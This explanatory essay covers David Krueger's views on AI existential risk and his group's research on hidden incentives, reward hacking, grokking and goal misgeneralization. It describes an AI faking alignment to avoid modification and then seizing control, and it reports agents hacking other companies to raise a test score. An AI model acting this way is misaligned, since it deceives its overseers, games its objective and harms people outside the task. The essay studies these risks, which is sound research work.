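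They also can't settle whether Krueger or Cotra was right about takeoff, which could start gradually and still finish suddenly. If AI took a year to double in ability and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings would fit into two years, with those after the fifth happening in the last 23 days. Someone who starts counting at the beginning would call this a two-year takeoff, while someone who waits until very smart AI is already common might say it took less than a month. In reality, progress would run into limits on chips and experiments well before the end.

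Cotra now says that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Most outside researchers had projected that it would take much longer, but a takeoff that started with the current acceleration and ended within a year would still fit the range she gave McLean.

### The slower route

Krueger attributed the danger of an out-of-control superintelligence to social failure as much as to technical mistakes. He told McLean that the "fundamental underlying issue" was humanity's failure to solve global coordination problems. He added that people have no agreed way to combine their different values, that many things can distort efforts to find out what they want, and that they often misstate their own preferences. If this continues, he said, the eventual result is something like "an out-of-control replicator", which the usual picture of a superintelligence describes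 reasonably well.

The story McLean heard most often was a takeover by a misaligned AI. In this story, someone builds a very capable system whose goals differ somewhat from its operator's. It may pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes it, and it seizes control of the world because control would help it achieve its goals. Alex Turner, another respondent, objected that language models usually understand what people mean from a few words. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had asked it to.

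Turner's objection applies less to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require an AI to want control. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI, without an openly hostile AI, could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over society's main systems. Krueger presented this to Robert Wright in September 2025 as his alternative to the takeover in Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book, according to the chapter list of Wright's *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse* (2025).

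A company might replace its accountants with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose business. The same thing happens in other jobs, until employers hardly need people. Nora Belrose told McLean that being able to work limits how poor an average person can become, and that this limit might disappear if AI does everything better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford what they need to survive. Daniel Filan suggested a milder ending, in which AI runs the economy and humans live in something like a wildlife preserve ("We get Australia"). That could still count as an existential catastrophe.

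Krueger had already described part of this process to McLean. He expected very strong incentives to use AI for more and more things, and doubted that laws alone would stop people, since drivers routinely ignore speed limits. He thought society would also have to police the norms around using AI.

A fast takeover might depend on a few systems and a short period, so a good safety test or an off switch could conceivably prevent it. Gradual disempowerment has no single point at which such a measure could stop it, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked. Keeping a human in charge of each decision would help only if that person could follow what the AI was doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

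On the other hand, a slow process gives people time to notice and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters who lose their jobs may well interrupt it by demanding taxes or limits on AI while politicians still need their votes. A country that imposed these alone might lose business to countries that didn't, which is presumably part of why *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination as well as regulation.

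The slow route is consistent with what Krueger told McLean about a takeoff of under a month, because it could lead to such a takeoff. The more factories, robots and decisions people had already handed over to AI, the less would be left for a superhuman system to seize.

### His estimate of the risk

In 2026 Mattila reported that Krueger believed human extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide changed course on AI safety. Because this estimate depends on what governments do, the overall chance of extinction could still be below 50%. As an invented example, if the chance is 60% if governments carry on as they are and 10% if they change course, and both are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

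Even that would be seven times the 5% median in the survey of machine learning researchers that McLean cites. Their estimates had no condition attached and covered other outcomes besides extinction. Krueger's condition therefore explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

The "less than five years" that Krueger mentioned on For Humanity is the time left to change course. His statement gives no date for extinction, which could come considerably later, especially by the slower route.

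## The research behind the interviews

Krueger's estimate of the risk is a personal judgement, but he and his students also used proofs and experiments on small systems to study some of the problems behind it.

### Incentives nobody intended

In his December 2020 interview on the Towards Data Science podcast, Krueger talked about managing AI's incentives. In the episode description, *64. David Krueger* (2020), the TDS team warns that a complex system may pick up secondary goals that help with its main one. For example, an advanced AI might find it useful to monopolise the Earth's resources.

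A paper he had posted three months earlier, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), shows that trouble can start with something much simpler. It considers a recommendation system that scores points for predicting what users will click. The system can score higher by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in the data a system receives caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift can be good, as when a driver heeds a collision warning and brakes, making the system's prediction false.

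An incentive here is a behaviour that would improve the system's score. Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive "hidden" if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would. For example, any machine learning system would score better by memorising the answers to its final test, but researchers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test data away from the system.

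One way to hide a system's incentive to change its users is to reward it only for immediate results. Changing users now improves only later scores, so the system seems to have no reason to learn to do it. The paper shows that this protection can fail even if the reward is unchanged.

The researchers tested this with a game in which a system plays against its own past self. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did in the round before:

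| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. Despite the names, defecting is the intended behaviour, because the researchers want a system that optimizes only for the present round. A system that cooperates fails the test because it is giving up reward now to get more later.

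With an ordinary learning algorithm, the system almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added an outer training loop, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Suppose one learner usually cooperates and another usually defects. In the latest round, the cooperator gets 0, because it also cooperated in the round before, and the defector gets −½. The outer loop compares these rewards and overwrites the defector with a copy of the cooperator, so cooperation can spread even though each learner trains only on its immediate reward.

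Each of these learners consists of a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. It cannot plan, so any foresight comes from the selection.

The problem was worse when the outer loop stepped in more often and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. It appeared even when the loop acted after every round, so that its time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, and so tends to get the better rewards. They found some support for this in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth. Without any outer loop, it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs after a contrived start that included a made-up memory of defecting and losing half a point. Without that start, it always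 learned to defect.

In another test, the system had to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance in the next, so the trick reduces total error over time if that variance is above 0.25. Systems given ordinary training did not learn the trick, but those trained with an outer loop and a large population often did.

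A company that tries several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best figures is arguably running an outer loop by hand. The experiments did not cover this case, but they give a reason to check what such a company is selecting for.

### The recommender and the remedy

The recommender study that Krueger later described to the University of Cambridge interviewer comes from the same paper. The study simulates ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system puts an article at the top of a user's page, that type of user becomes more interested in the topic. Users who like what they see also come back more often, and the others less often. A small neural network learns to predict clicks.

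Over 20 trials, adding an outer loop made predictions more accurate and training faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further. The user base changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The outer loop increased these changes only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. In weaker systems it reduced them, perhaps because a system has to predict fairly well to exploit the incentive.

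The researchers built the simulated users to change in response to what they saw, so the study cannot show how much real recommenders change real people. It shows only that an outer loop can increase the change. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, including one that made users' loyalty shift faster than their interests.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so the outer loop should no longer favour learners that cooperate. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and an outer loop acting every round.

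When combined with the outer loop, the method made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed in the recommender. Krueger and colleagues think it does not suit this case because the users in each copy come to differ, so the best recommendations in one copy are no longer the best in another. Real groups of users also differ, so this is a serious limitation.

The researchers wanted a system with no incentive to change its users or to keep them the same. Rewarding it for keeping them the same would not be a good substitute. People sometimes change their minds because of good arguments or evidence, and the researchers did not want to prevent that.

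### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

The recommender's designers wanted good predictions and used measured accuracy as a proxy for that goal, but the system could also raise its accuracy by changing its users. In a forum profile from his Cambridge years, Krueger listed "reward modeling and reward gaming" among his interests. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective while doing worse on the intended one.

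Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Krueger was one of the four authors. They compare policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

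J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. If no such switch exists, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets points only for the attic, it will rate cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The robot's points and the owner's are then a hackable pair. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Any plan the robot rates higher than another gains at least 1 point from those two rooms and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so it is never worse for the owner.

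Rewarding every room equally can also go wrong. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. The robot will prefer any two rooms to any one. This is harmless, because even the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, which is more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot will still prefer the attic and the bedroom to the kitchen alone, and the owner loses half a point.

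These results assume that the robot definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. If it can act at random, an unhackable pair can become hackable. This happens in the earlier case where the owner values all three rooms at 1 and the robot gets points for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans only the attic, it gets 1 point and the owner gets a value of 1. If it cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well, it gets 0.5 points on average and the owner gets 1.5.

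Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If a system can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks all policies as the true reward does is just as good as the true reward, while a proxy that gives them all the same score is useless.

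The reason is roughly geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation, and expected reward rises steadily in one direction across the space of these points. If a proxy rises towards the north and the true reward rises towards the north-east, a step to the west-north-west raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. When the system can step in every direction, a step like this exists unless the two rewards rise in exactly the same direction. Limiting the system to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly but not fully predictable, doesn't help, because there is still room to step in every direction.

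The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies it ranked differently first tie, before any pair reverses order. This gives an unhackable proxy because a tie does not count as hacking.

However, the proxy may differ from the true reward only in that one tie, so it may be almost as hard to write down. The researchers worked through a tiny environment with four deterministic policies, where reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. In each of the 12, they could treat one pair of policies as equal, but treating any three as equal made the reward constant.

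The theorem for stochastic policies rules out a complete guarantee that it is safe to specify a narrow task, such as cleaning, without describing everything else people care about. It also rules out such a guarantee for rewards that a system learns from human feedback. Skalse and colleagues call these learned rewards "almost certainly hackable" and recommend using them to train a system in a controlled setting, then checking the system before deployment.

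The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. That possibility alone makes the pair hackable, though it is no cause for concern. The definition also treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one. Even when a pair is hackable, training may never find the harmful policy. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

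Later researchers have used the definition more narrowly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but particularly strict. The paper proves that its repaired reward is not hackable when the comparison includes only the best policy for that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker, but researchers can obtain it.

In 2022, Skalse and his co-authors wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. This is no longer safe to assume for the most capable systems, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they hacked other companies to get a better test score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with loopholes, but notes that the two overlap. The OpenAI case looks mostly like a loophole, which developers would usually close by fixing the environment rather than the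 score. OpenAI could have learned from the theorem that some harmful way of scoring higher probably existed, but not that its agents would find one.

### Learning curves and learned goals

Krueger and Trazzi also discussed decomposing learning curves, which show how a system's performance changes during training. The group published a paper on such curves in March 2023, two months after the episode came out.

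Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, try to explain two odd behaviours of neural networks. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right while doing little better than chance on new ones, then learns to handle the new ones much later. In double descent, performance on new examples improves, gets worse and improves again. They treat a network as a collection of patterns that it learns at different speeds. In their account, the network quickly learns simple rules of thumb that work on new examples, then memorises the training examples, which does not help with new ones. It learns the most general rule last, and that rule eventually dominates its predictions.

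Each pattern's chance of getting a training example right follows an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

Here t is training time, γ the highest success rate the pattern can reach, α how fast the network learns it, and b the midpoint of the rise. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Suppose it has memorised every training example, and the success rate of its general rule then rises from 0% to 90%. Training accuracy stays at 100%. If memorisation is useless on new examples and the network uses the general rule wherever both work, accuracy on new examples rises from 0% to 90%.

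The researchers could turn one odd shape into the other by changing how well the rules of thumb and the general rule could perform. They also predicted that grokking would appear when a network gets larger, as well as when it trains for longer. They confirmed this by training transformers of different sizes to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. The networks first learned that zero divided by anything is zero, which fits the researchers' account, and then fell below chance on the other problems as they memorised.

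The successful prediction is better evidence than the matching curves, because a model with several adjustable numbers per pattern can fit many shapes. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) still describes learning speed as one of several explanations and says the mechanism behind double descent is not fully understood.

Davies and colleagues hoped that a better theory would help predict when a network gains a dangerous ability. A system that tries to win its operator's approval might behave well until it can deceive the operator for a higher score. They admitted that the same theory could speed up the development of dangerous systems, and offered only a speculative argument that it would help safety more.

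The group also studied systems that learn the wrong goal from a reward that seemed fine. *What is David Krueger working on?*, a short summary of his research, describes an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and others, 2022). The researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent went to the top right anyway. In the original mazes, getting the cheese and going to the top right earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell from a high score which goal the agent had learned.

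### How far this supports his pessimism

Krueger told Trazzi that the bar for existential safety was "really, really high". The theorem on stochastic policies shows that one very high bar can't be met: no useful proxy is safe against every possible policy unless it is equivalent to the true reward. But using a hackable reward could still be safe if training reliably avoided the harmful policies, and the theorem doesn't show that this is impossible. Skalse and colleagues suggest studying how likely training is to reach such policies, and list alternatives to maximising a reward, such as having a system imitate people.

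Context swapping is more direct evidence for a practical kind of pessimism. It worked in two simple tests but failed in a somewhat more realistic one, so a developer who ran only the simple tests might have thought the problem was solved. However, it was one remedy from 2020, and its failure is little evidence of what other methods could do.

The advice to check a system before deploying it fits his argument about coordination better. Checking takes time, and the maze agent shows that it has to cover situations unlike those in training, which takes longer. Krueger expected companies in a race to skimp on this work. The papers can't show that he was right about the companies, but they make it harder to argue that a good score is reason enough to skip the checks.
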